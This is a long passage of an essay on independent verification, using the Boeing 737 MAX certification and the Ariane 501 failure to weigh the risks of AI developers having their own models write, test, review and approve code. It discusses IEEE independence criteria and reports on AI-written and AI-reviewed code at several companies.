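# What failures of delegated certification show about letting developers' AI verify their own code

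## Certification, independent checking and AI that checks its own code

Certification is a formal finding by a regulator, or a body the regulator recognises, that a product meets a set of requirements. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airliners as safe. Most software never goes through a similar process. The company that makes it checks it by its own methods, and customers either trust the company or do some testing of their own. Where a fault could kill people or destroy something very expensive, regulators and large buyers usually want a check by someone other than the developer, the company responsible for the product.

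Regulators often delegate part of that check by authorising outsiders, often the developer's own employees, to make findings on their behalf. Brookings' *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority* reports defenders' argument that delegation lets an agency with limited resources draw on industry expertise. Delegation is more common than people tend to assume. The US Department of Agriculture, for instance, wrote a rule that passes parts of hog inspection to slaughterhouse employees.

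Software companies now face a similar choice, because the AI models that write their code can also write the specification, tests, proof and review that the companies rely on to accept it. It is not yet clear how much to trust such checks. But engineers in aviation and spaceflight have relied on checks that were weaker than they looked, and investigators have documented what followed.

### Verification and validation

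Verification checks whether a product meets its specification, which states what the product must do and under what conditions. Validation checks whether the specification itself is right. NASA sums up verification as "you built it right" and validation as "you built the right thing".

NASA credits both definitions to IEEE 1012, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) standard on verification and validation, now in a newer edition (IEEE, 2025). According to an earlier edition (IEEE, 2005), solving the right problem can involve modelling physical laws correctly, implementing business rules, and using proper assumptions about the surrounding system.

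An invented example shows how a program can pass verification and fail validation. A company charges $30 per calendar month for a subscription. A ticket, meaning a short written request for a change, asks for a function that gives customers who cancel early the unused part of their fee. Somebody turns this into a specification: for a fee F and a number of days used d, where d lies between 0 and 30, the refund R is

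R = F × (30 − d) / 30

A programmer implements exactly that. The tests pass. They check that cancelling returns $30 after 0 days, $15 after 15 days and nothing after 30 days. A mathematical proof could show that the code returns the specified R for every permitted value of d.

A customer uses the service for all 28 days of February and cancels. The function refunds $2 for two days that do not exist. In March another customer cancels after 31 days, a value outside the range in the specification. Unless other code rejects that value, the formula gives minus $1 and the company charges the customer $1 for cancelling. Further tests drawn from the same specification would not expose the February error, because they take their expected answers from the formula. To find it, somebody has to question the assumption that every month has 30 days.

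A National Academies committee that studied the Space Shuttle's software in the early 1990s remarked in *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* that practitioners no longer try to keep verification and validation separate. That does little harm as long as somebody still does the validation.

### Three kinds of independence

Separate checkers are needed because authors are poor at finding their own mistakes. IEEE 1012 reserves the term "independent verification and validation" for work by an organisation that is independent of the developer in three respects.

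Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in development, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own test tools. If they must share a tool with the developer, they test it first, so that a fault in the tool cannot hide a fault in the software. In the US Navy's Trident submarine programme, for example, one naval laboratory wrote the software and a separate one checked it.

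Managerial independence means that the checkers belong to a different organisation from the developers, choose for themselves what to examine and how, and report their findings without needing the developers' approval. At the time of the National Academies study, the safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center had this kind of independence from the Shuttle programme, because it answered to the centre's director.

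Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls the money for checking, so that nobody can weaken the check by moving its budget elsewhere. The same Johnson office lacked this independence because part of its funding came from the Shuttle programme. NASA's later policy, set out in *Software Independent Verification and Validation*, is to fund and manage such checking independently of the project being checked.

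These are matters of degree. IEEE graded five common arrangements in its 2004 edition:

| Form | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate organisation that reports to the contractor in charge of the whole system | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation that works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
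| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not the authors | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, mainly checking that the team follows its procedures | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

IEEE objects to the internal form partly because of pressure from colleagues, and partly because staff of the same company may overlook an error if they share the assumption that hid it from the developers. A shared blind spot is a fault that the checker misses for the same reason that the developer made it. For example, a colleague who also thinks of a month as 30 days will approve the refund function even after reading it carefully.

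Independence has drawbacks too. Internal checkers already know the system, while an outside team has to learn it. The Air Force told the National Academies committee that the farther checkers were from the daily work, the longer their findings took to reach the developers. IEEE therefore bases the form of independence on how serious a failure would be. Regulations and standards generally require the classical form for software whose failure could cause loss of life or of a whole mission, and very little other software is checked that way.

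### The four parts of a software check

It helps to take a software check apart, because a different party can supply each part.

The specification can come from a regulator's rules, a customer's contract, an industry standard or the developer's engineers. It can also come from an AI model that reads a two-line ticket and fills in the rest, including details nobody thought to decide, such as how many days count as a month.

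The code can come from the developer's programmers, a supplier, an AI model or an older product. When it comes from an older product, the developer often claims what can be called reuse credit, which means people accept the component without full new checking because it worked or was approved elsewhere.

Evidence that code meets its specification comes mainly from tests, formal proofs and reviews. Tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. A formal proof covers every input that the specification allows. In a review, someone reads the code to look for mistakes. The developer's staff, an outside laboratory, the AI model that wrote the code or a rival company's model could supply any of these. Proofs are slightly different because a proof checker, a program that goes through a formal proof step by step, gives the same result whoever wrote the proof. But a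 proof shows only that the code matches the specification, so it doesn't reveal errors in the specification itself.

The last step is deciding whether to accept the work. For an airliner, an FAA official or a company employee with authority delegated by the FAA makes this decision. For ordinary software, an engineer usually decides whether to approve a change before the team merges it into the shared codebase. An automatic rule or an AI model can also make the decision.

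Knowing that somebody checked a piece of software is of little use without knowing who supplied each part of the check. A government official who signs the final approval may be relying on a specification, tests and analysis that all came from the applicant.

### Developer-run AI verification

Suppose the company with the refund ticket is an AI developer and gives the ticket to its own model. The model writes the function, the three tests and a formal contract, which is a machine-checkable statement of what must be true before the function runs (d lies between 0 and 30) and afterwards (the refund equals the formula). The tests pass, and a proof tool confirms that the code satisfies the contract. The company's software then gives the ticket, code, contract and tests to a second instance of the same model, which has no memory of the first one's work. The second instance finds that they agree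 with one another and approves the change. The software merges it without any person having read it, and the February customers get their $2.

Developer-run AI verification is an arrangement of this type, in which the developer's own AI writes the code and also supplies the specification, tests, proof or review that the developer uses to accept it. The refund case is an extreme version, in which the AI supplies all of these and also makes the decision. The definition still applies if an engineer gives the final approval, because the engineer's evidence came from the AI that wrote the code.

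Most of the technical independence is missing. Both instances run on the same weights, the numbers that training produced, so if one tends to treat a month as 30 days, the other probably does too. The second instance also starts from a contract that the first one wrote, whereas IEEE calls for checkers to form their own understanding of the problem. The remaining independence is that the second instance has not followed the first one's reasoning, so it may notice slips that the first one missed.

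GitHub, the code-hosting company, found that separate runs of one model can spot different bugs, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026). Combining models from different companies worked somewhat better. On 219 proposed changes to open-source projects, a model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, against 61.3% for the best arrangement with a single model. GitHub sells this kind of review and ran the test itself. Even if the results are accurate, five percentage points is a modest gain, and the two models together still missed about a third of the critical bugs.

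The review has no managerial independence, because the company chooses the reviewing model, writes its instructions, decides which changes it reviews and which objections block a merge, and can switch it off. The review has no financial independence either, because the same company pays for both writing and reviewing the code and bears the cost when a review delays a release. Using a rival's model as the reviewer would change neither of these.

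On IEEE's scale, the arrangement is closest to the internal form, though it is hard to place exactly. IEEE prefers that internal checkers not be the people who developed the software. It had human staff in mind, so the 2004 edition does not address whether a second instance of a model counts as a different person.

None of this makes the arrangement wrong for a refund function, because an error of a few dollars falls near the bottom of the four integrity levels IEEE uses to decide how much checking a program needs. The harder case is using it for software whose failure would be serious.

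### How much code is at stake

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code as a preview. The figure counts lines merged to production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because the tracing has gaps and because some of the remaining lines came from automatic generators rather than people. However, the company is counting its own code, and it acknowledges that lines measure quantity over quality.

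The 80% figure also covers only authorship. Anthropic's engineers were still directing and reviewing the work, but an automated Claude reviewer was by then reading proposed changes before they merged. Anthropic described human review as a new bottleneck, and a company with that bottleneck has a reason to let AI do more of the checking.

Later reports suggest that this is happening. In October 2026, *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) described a search for the least human review time that does not raise the number of incidents or reverts (merged changes that the team has to undo). @IT's *まだPRで疲弊してるの？*, a Japanese summary of the same post, adds that the team requires no human approval for changes that its software classes as low-risk, once they pass the automated reviews. Anthropic has begun to offer customers a similar service, Claude Ship, in which Claude can approve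 routine changes where a team's policy allows. According to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, the company warned that the product may miss bugs and advised most customers to start in a mode that only observes.

Anthropic is not alone in this. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI product for which the company's coding agent, Codex, wrote all the code, including the tests, under human direction. Outside the AI companies the evidence is thinner. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of these, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote, but only 14% said their organisations had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. A vendor of AI code review sponsored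 the survey, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution.

### Two precedents that differ

The two main precedents for letting developers' AI verify their own code went wrong in different ways. The FAA delegated much of the Boeing 737 MAX's certification to Boeing under its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, which lets a company's own staff approve compliance for the agency. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The questions in that case are about who the checkers worked for, what they could see and whom they could tell.

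The other precedent is the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, in 1996, after engineers carried over software from Ariane 4 without a full new review against the new rocket's flight path. The problem was trusting software on the strength of its earlier use, which can happen without a conflict of interest. Under IEEE's guidance, reused software needs special consideration when it came from a system with a different function or application, and a good operating record may not reveal errors that only the new conditions would trigger.

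The refund function could have failed in either way. A reviewer under pressure to ship might have noticed the problem with February and approved the code anyway. Or the formula might have come from an older product that billed in 30-day periods, where it had worked correctly for years. Sending the code to an outside laboratory would have dealt with the pressure, but the laboratory would have missed the error if it had accepted those years of service as its evidence.

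## Accident inquiries: the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. The FAA approved the first MAX model on March 8, 2017, after about five years of work. On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. In both aircraft, new flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down repeatedly because one sensor was giving false readings. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash.

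Several official bodies then examined how MCAS had got through certification. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the most detailed account of what Boeing's employees knew. The committee received an estimated 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen interviews. Its Democratic majority staff wrote the report, in harsher language than the other inquiries used, and the Boeing emails and minutes they quote are more useful as evidence than their own characterizations.

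The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), is narrower and more technical. The FAA set up the JATR with 28 members from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, under a former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator. The FAA members had taken no part in certifying the MAX, but the FAA set the review's scope. The Office of Inspector General (OIG) audits the Transportation Department, which includes the FAA. Department of Transportation OIG (2020) gives a timeline of the certification without making recommendations, and the office followed it with a full audit in 2021.

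### How Boeing employees make findings for the FAA

A manufacturer must show that its design complies with the rules, and the FAA must find that it does. US law lets the FAA delegate the examination, testing and inspection behind a certificate to qualified private persons. Under the ODA programme, it delegates them to a unit inside the company. For an airliner, the work goes roughly like this:

1. Boeing applies for a type certificate, which is the FAA's approval of a design, or for an amendment to an existing one.
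2. Boeing proposes certification plans, which set out how it will show that the aircraft meets the regulations.
3. The FAA decides which plans to retain, meaning that it oversees them directly, and which to delegate.
4. On delegated plans, Boeing employees called authorized representatives review their colleagues' evidence and make the finding for the FAA.
5. The FAA's Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office supervises the company's unit and makes the findings on retained items.

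The FAA itself decides which regulations apply, writes special conditions when the existing rules do not fit a new feature, and issues the certificate. It also negotiates issue papers with the applicant to settle unusual or disputed points, and it must close all of them before it certifies the aircraft. The company's unit can take over the detailed findings that a given part meets a given rule.

The FAA at first delegated 35 of the MAX 8's 93 certification plans (38%), according to the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020). The committee, a panel of aviation experts that the Transportation Secretary appointed to review the FAA's aircraft certification process, added that the split changed over the five years as the FAA's confidence in the design and in Boeing's ability to manage the work shifted. JATR found that the oversight office had delegated "a high percentage" of approvals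 and findings to Boeing's unit.

That office is small, with 47 staff according to World of Aviation's report on the 2021 audit. JATR concluded that a lack of resources may have left too few FAA specialists on the MAX, and that some of the office's engineers had limited experience of key technical aspects of the aircraft. Such a shortage can also distort the choice of which work to retain, because an office with no expert in a subject has a reason to delegate it. JATR members recommended that the office have enough experienced staff to remove that constraint.

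On IEEE's scale, an authorized representative is an internal checker, because they work for Boeing alongside the designers. Under the ODA, they also have a duty to represent the FAA, and much of the House committee's evidence concerns how much difference that duty made.

### MCAS and the two crashes

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted in a different position. This changed how the aircraft handled in some manoeuvres, and without a correction Boeing risked failing the FAA's handling rules. The correction was MCAS, a function in the flight control computer that moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail that pitches the aircraft up or down. Boeing at first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed.

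The MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the fuselage, a vane that measures the angle at which the aircraft meets the air, but MCAS acted on the reading of only one. If that reading was much too high, the software pushed the nose down in ordinary flight. The pilots could move the stabilizer back with switches, but MCAS could then reset and push again. The FAA (2022) lists three safety issues first in the summary of its review before the MAX returned to service: the single sensor, the repeated commands after a reset, and how far MCAS could move the stabilizer.

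The Lion Air aircraft had shown the fault a day earlier. A mechanic in Denpasar fitted a refurbished vane, and on the next flight MCAS activated on its false reading. A third pilot, riding in the cockpit off duty, recognised the problem and told the crew to use two cutout switches that remove electrical power from the stabilizer. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain logged several warnings but did not mention the switches. The next crew faced the same fault without that information, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before they lost control.

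The Ethiopian Airlines aircraft had no known technical problems. Its left vane began giving false readings after a normal takeoff, and MCAS activated four times in about six minutes.

Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors, not just the software. According to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), they concluded that Boeing was the catalyst but the crash would not have happened without the other factors. Euronews (2019) groups the causes as design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems, and reports their finding that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to a malfunction of the system. On maintenance, the House committee says the investigators rejected photographs that supposedly documented the vane's repair because they showed a different aircraft.

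Some people also blamed the pilots, although the Lion Air captain had more than 5,100 hours on 737s and the Ethiopian captain had more than 5,500. A certification process has to assume that sensors will fail and that crews will leave things out of logbooks. JATR's chairman also wrote that designs should minimise reliance on pilots as the main protection against a hazard.

### What the FAA chose to examine

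Because Boeing applied for an amended certificate, the review covered only what had changed since the previous 737 and the areas those changes affected. The angle-of-attack vanes, whose failure set off both crashes, had not changed and were not affected by any change, so they fell outside the review even though MCAS now depended on them. JATR found that the FAA and Boeing had followed this rule correctly, and recommended widening it to include areas that affect a change.

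The FAA also relied on Boeing's description of MCAS to decide how closely to review it. Boeing showed the FAA 482 slides at a briefing in May 2012, and only two lines of text mentioned MCAS, according to an account of the OIG's timeline in Insurance Journal (2020). Boeing presented MCAS as a minor modification to an existing system that worked only at higher speeds, which was more or less accurate at the time.

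Minutes of an internal Boeing meeting in June 2013 show that employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing function, because emphasising it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". The House committee reports that an authorized representative, who acted for the FAA, concurred, and it found no evidence that the representative told the agency. The description was not exactly false, because MCAS did work alongside Speed Trim, but the employees chose it partly to reduce scrutiny.

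Nobody then singled MCAS out for review by human factors specialists, who study how people interact with machines. JATR found that, as a result, nobody designed tests of how pilots would cope with it. JATR also noted that the FAA had very few such specialists on its certification staff.

JATR believes that a full description of MCAS would probably have changed how the FAA handled it. Boeing was using the stabilizer to change how heavy the control column felt to the pilot, a use the regulations had never anticipated. If the FAA's technical staff had understood that, they would probably have required an issue paper, and Boeing would have had to negotiate the matter directly with the agency. The resulting analysis would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the tail surface that pilots move with the column. JATR's members made this judgement with hindsight, though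 they are professionals in the field.

The FAA originally reserved the right to review MCAS itself, but late in the process it delegated final approval to Boeing. Given what its certification engineers knew, this may have looked like a sensible way to save effort.

### After the design changed

Flight tests showed that the MAX handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover those conditions. Less air flows over the wing and tail at low speed, so the stabilizer had to move further to have the same effect. In March 2016, two senior managers approved raising the limit on each movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

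Boeing's safety case assumed that a pilot would recognise a false activation and respond within four seconds. JATR gives the rate of movement as 0.27 degrees a second, which makes it possible to work out how far one false activation would move the stabilizer before the pilot responded:

| Pilot responds after | Original limit (0.6 degrees) | 2016 limit (2.5 degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 1.1 degrees |
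| 10 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

The columns show that the redesign made the four-second assumption more important. Under the original limit, the stabilizer stopped after about two seconds, so a slow response gave the aircraft longer to pitch down but did not move the stabilizer any further. Under the new limit, it kept moving for about nine seconds, and a slow pilot would face more than twice the movement that Boeing had judged manageable. The columns do not compare danger directly, because the original version worked at high speed, where a small movement has more effect.

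The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test flights. A test pilot deliberately waits, typically one second to recognise a failure and three more to react, before starting to recover. Unlike an airline pilot on a routine flight, the test pilot knows which failure is coming and what to do about it. JATR found that manufacturers had nevertheless adopted the figure as a design assumption, and that they had to justify their recognition time only if it was shorter than one second. The team could find no study supporting the guidance. A NASA study of airline pilots had found substantially longer times, even for events the pilots were expecting.

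This was a failure of validation, as the previous section uses the term. An engineer could verify that the stabilizer would move only about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, but nobody had checked that four seconds was the right number.

Because Boeing expected pilots to recover in time, it also gave MCAS a less critical safety rating, which exempted the system from more complex safety assessments.

There was a separate problem in the probability calculation. For the MCAS failure that Boeing rated "hazardous", the required probability was no more than one in ten million. Boeing's assessment multiplied the probability of the system failing by one in a thousand, the chance it assigned to the aircraft being in the relevant part of its flight envelope, meaning its range of speeds and manoeuvres. With P as the probability of the system failing, the requirement becomes:

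P × 10⁻³ ≤ 10⁻⁷, so P ≤ 10⁻⁴

So the system itself could fail a thousand times more often than the overall target and still pass. JATR considered this approach non-standard because the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance for choosing flight-test cases, not for calculating failure risks.

JATR found that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard and safety assessments to reflect the redesign. The House committee went further, finding that Boeing did not re-evaluate the system after the redesign or analyse what single or multiple failures would now do. JATR also found that the MCAS design reused data, architecture and assumptions from a previous aircraft configuration without enough analysis of whether they suited the new one.

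Boeing didn't tell the FAA's certification engineers about MCAS's new authority, and AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that the company failed to submit certification documents on the changes. The FAA's flight-test staff knew that MCAS now worked over a wider range of speeds, but this information did not reach the engineers who needed it. JATR attributed this to Boeing and the FAA passing fragmented information among groups that had little contact with one another.

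Within hours of the MCAS redesign's approval, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove references to MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps, but either way, the FAA board that decides what training pilots need could no longer assess MCAS properly.

Michael Teal, the chief project engineer and one of the managers who approved the redesign, told committee staff that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, and said of them that "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me".

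### What the authorized representatives knew

In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a flight simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing's own hazard assessment had determined that a reaction time longer than 10 seconds could be catastrophic. One session with one pilot is weak evidence about pilots in general, and it tested the earlier design, but the result should at least have prompted more tests before Boeing relied on pilots responding within four seconds to a system with four times the authority.

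The result appeared in at least six internal Boeing documents on MCAS's requirements between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorized representatives knew about it. The House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing confirmed that it had no record of sharing the documents and said it had no obligation to do so.

In December 2015, a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight on which MCAS had countered the pilot's trim inputs, a representative raised concerns about faulty readings from the sensor. Boeing colleagues, particularly test pilots, discounted these concerns. When another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue, a colleague replied that he did not think so, except that pilots could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", much as the crews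 of both accident flights later did.

People inside Boeing raised the right questions more than two years before the first crash. The representatives' technical judgement was fine, and an FAA engineer with the same evidence might have done no better. But the questions went to colleagues who had reasons to think the design was finished, and the committee found that the representative who raised the 2016 concerns did not inform the FAA.

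The last case concerns an alert that should have lit up when the two vanes disagreed. Boeing had approved software that tied the alert to an optional display, which left it inoperative on more than 80% of the MAX fleet. Boeing noticed in August 2017. An authorized representative agreed to a plan to put off the fix until 2020, and Boeing kept delivering aircraft without telling the FAA or the airlines. By the time of the Lion Air crash, it had delivered about 200 with the fault. Boeing did not consider the alert critical to safety, and the FAA agreed that safety rules did not require it. But the alert was part of the approved design, so the FAA held that it had to work on every aircraft.

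The House committee counts four instances in which representatives failed to act for the FAA: the 2013 decision about how to describe MCAS, the simulator result, the 2016 concerns and the alert. It concedes that not all of them broke FAA rules or guidance. Its evidence is mostly a lack of records, and a representative could have told an FAA engineer something without writing it down. But the FAA's certification engineers learned how MCAS worked only after the first crash, so it is unlikely that representatives told them much informally.

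JATR members recommended that the FAA make sure Boeing's representatives could speak to FAA certification engineers "without fear of punitive action or process violation". They also asked whether the ODA process had become so bureaucratic that it stifled communication. If so, some representatives may have kept quiet because contacting the FAA directly was not routine.

### The pressure to avoid simulator training

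Boeing had a financial reason to keep MCAS small. Under a 2011 contract, it had to cut the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on another 191, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Avoiding simulator training was a formal design objective of the programme, and Boeing had recognised early on that MCAS put that objective at risk.

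The House committee documents other signs of pressure. In 2012, Boeing cut 2,000 hours from regression testing of the aircraft's electronics, which repeats tests to check that changes have not broken anything. In 2013, managers rejected an engineer's request for an additional airspeed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have triggered simulator training. Managers also kept a countdown clock in a conference room to mark the programme's milestones. The programme's head called it an "excitement generator" and said that being thorough mattered too. I would not read much into the clock, since every large engineering project has a schedule. The Southwest clause is better evidence because it put a price on one specific regulatory decision.

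It is harder to show that pressure changed what a particular authorized representative did. JATR heard reports of undue pressure on representatives working on the MAX, and Boeing's 2016 survey of its representatives found that many perceived it. The OIG found evidence of undue pressure in Boeing's unit during the same years but, according to Insurance Journal, none of the issues related directly to work on the MAX. In the four cases that the House committee summarises, representatives went along with colleagues or failed to pass on information, but the summary does not describe a manager ordering any of them to change a finding. The June 2013 minutes come closest to showing a motive, because they record both the wish to avoid certification and training costs and the representative's agreement.

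The House committee reports that FAA managers overruled the agency's own technical experts on lightning protection for another Boeing aircraft, the 787. That case did not involve MCAS, but it suggests that moving a decision from Boeing to the FAA would not have removed Boeing's influence over it.

The problem continued after the crashes. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee investigated after hearing from whistleblowers and concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests during the MAX's recertification. The tests measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, which Boeing had misjudged in the original certification.

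### A process that Boeing and the FAA followed

The Department of Transportation OIG's 2021 audit found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that limitations in the FAA's guidance and processes had led to "a significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. It also found that the structure of Boeing's ODA did not ensure that its personnel were adequately independent.

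This finding seems to conflict with the earlier timeline, in which the same office had faulted Boeing for not submitting documents on the changes to MCAS. One possible explanation is that the process required very little. For example, Boeing did not have to hand over the internal documents that contained the 10-second result. The FAA responded in 2020 that its certification process relies on "complete, candid information from manufacturers". If the process depended on manufacturers' candor but did not require it, following the process guaranteed little.

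The inquiries reached different conclusions about the certification system. The House committee argued that the regulatory system must be fundamentally flawed if an aircraft model that complied with the rules could crash twice in five months, and it accused the FAA of regulatory capture, meaning the agency had come to serve the company it regulated. The Special Committee found the certification system effective, though in need of improvement. It reported that experts had consistently told it that applying for an entirely new certificate would not have led to closer scrutiny or a safer MAX.

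I find that last claim hard to accept in full. A new certificate would have required Boeing to certify every part again, including the angle-of-attack vanes, and JATR's account suggests that the narrower review missed the connection between the vanes and MCAS. But a wider review would still have started from Boeing's description of MCAS. The Special Committee also described its approach as collaborative rather than investigatory, and its interviewees included Boeing engineers and FAA staff who had worked on the MAX. They may have been right, but they had some stake in the answer.

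The months between the crashes give some idea of what better information would have achieved. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA's certification engineers reviewed MCAS in detail, and some of them saw a full picture of how it worked for the first time. The FAA then issued a directive on how pilots should respond to a runaway stabilizer, and Boeing began to redesign the software under FAA supervision, with a target date of April 12, 2019. The Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed about a month before that date. By then the FAA had the facts it had lacked during certification, and it still judged that the MAX could keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

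The inquiries also do not settle how much the extent of delegation mattered. JATR held that delegating a large share of the work does not in itself compromise safety if the FAA is adequately engaged and provides adequate oversight, and that the trouble with the MAX was that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's proposals independently. I think this is right, though incomplete. If the FAA had kept the final approval of MCAS but nobody had told its engineers about the 2016 redesign, they would have thought they were approving a system with a limit of 0.6 degrees.

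## Accident inquiries: reused software in Ariane 501 and Therac-25

Several Boeing employees knew things about MCAS that the FAA did not, but the inquiry into the first Ariane 5 flight found nothing similar. The companies that built the rocket and the experts who reviewed it all seem to have accepted the same wrong assumption about a piece of software, partly because the software had worked on an older rocket. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, also ran software from earlier models, though its manufacturer was slow to accept that anything was wrong.

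### How flight 501 failed

Ariane 5 is a European launcher that the European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency CNES developed to follow Ariane 4. Its first flight, Flight 501, left Kourou in French Guiana on June 4, 1996. About 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded. Le Lann (1996) estimated in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* that the accident cost about 1.9 billion French francs ($370 million) and caused a year's delay.

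The heads of the two agencies appointed an Inquiry Board of nine people from research institutes, defence agencies and aerospace companies in five countries, led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. Its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), came out on July 19, about five weeks after the Board started work.

The failure began in the inertial reference system (SRI, after its French initials). An SRI measures which way the rocket is pointing and how it is moving, and sends the data to the main on-board computer, which steers by swivelling the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two SRIs with identical hardware and software, one active and the other running on standby. Their design was practically the same as on Ariane 4, particularly the software.

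Before launch, an SRI has to work out which way is down and which way is north by sensing gravity and the Earth's rotation while the rocket stands still. This is called alignment. Once the rocket is moving, the calculation is meaningless because the software treats the movement as sensor error.

On Ariane 4, if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, realigning the SRI would take 45 minutes or more, and the rocket could miss a short launch window. Engineers therefore let alignment run for 50 seconds after the SRI entered flight mode, which gave the ground equipment time to take back control. The Ariane programme used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the programme kept it so that the two rockets could share software. The Board presumed that the engineers did not want to change software that worked well.

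The Board's chain of events, as SIAM News' *Inquiry Board Traces Ariane 5 Failure to Overflow Error* reproduces it, runs roughly as follows:

1. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the alignment function in the standby SRI tried to convert a number from a 64-bit floating-point format to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. The number was the horizontal bias (BH), which is related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. It was too large, so the conversion raised an exception, a signal that the program cannot continue normally.
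2. The SRI's specification required the processor to shut down after any exception, so the standby unit stopped.
3. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit stopped for the same reason. The on-board computer could not switch to the backup because the backup had already failed.
4. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the on-board computer read as flight data.
5. The on-board computer swivelled the nozzles as far as they would go, to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, began to break up, and destroyed itself as designed.

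The evidence for this account is very strong. Searchers recovered both SRIs from the swamp and savanna near the launch pad, and investigators read the details of the failure from their memories. Simulations using the actual trajectory of flight 501 then reproduced the same sequence of events.

The shutdown rule makes sense for a random hardware failure, where the broken unit shuts down and the healthy one takes over, but a design error is in both units. The Board traced the rule to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures, and noted that the SRIs could have kept sending their best estimates instead. Le Lann, a researcher at the French computer science institute INRIA, argued that more identical units would not have helped, since a fault of this kind brings down all of them. A milder version of the same problem arises when one instance of an AI model checks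 code written by another instance of the same model.

### Why the conversion had no protection

The programmers knew that a conversion could overflow, but adding code to handle this in every conversion would have used more processor time, and the programme had set a maximum load of 80% for the SRI's computer. So they analysed every operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected, including BH, because they reasoned that these were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Project partners at several contractual levels agreed to this.

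The reasoning was wrong for the variable BH on Ariane 5. The Board found that nobody had analysed or fully understood what values BH could take if alignment continued after lift-off. It also found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to study the unprotected variables.

The conclusion was nevertheless right for Ariane 4. According to Lions, BH could not exceed the limit in the first 40 seconds of an Ariane 4 flight. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast and reached the limit after about 30 seconds. If BH rose steadily, in proportion to horizontal velocity, Ariane 4 would have needed about 5 × 30 = 150 seconds to reach it, long after its alignment function would have stopped. The real relationship was surely less simple, but an engineer who thought only about Ariane 4 could have called this a large margin without being careless.

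### Why tests and reviews missed it

The SRI's supplier tested the unit rigorously against environmental conditions, beyond what Ariane 5 was expected to need, but nobody tested it with Ariane 5's countdown, flight sequence and trajectory. Engineers could have done this on the ground by feeding the SRI simulated accelerometer signals and using a turntable to imitate the rocket's turns. The Board concluded that such a test would have exposed the fault.

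Nobody tested the SRI on the Ariane 5 trajectory, mainly because its specification left that trajectory out, as the partners had jointly agreed. The supplier could therefore verify the SRI thoroughly against its specification and still miss the error.

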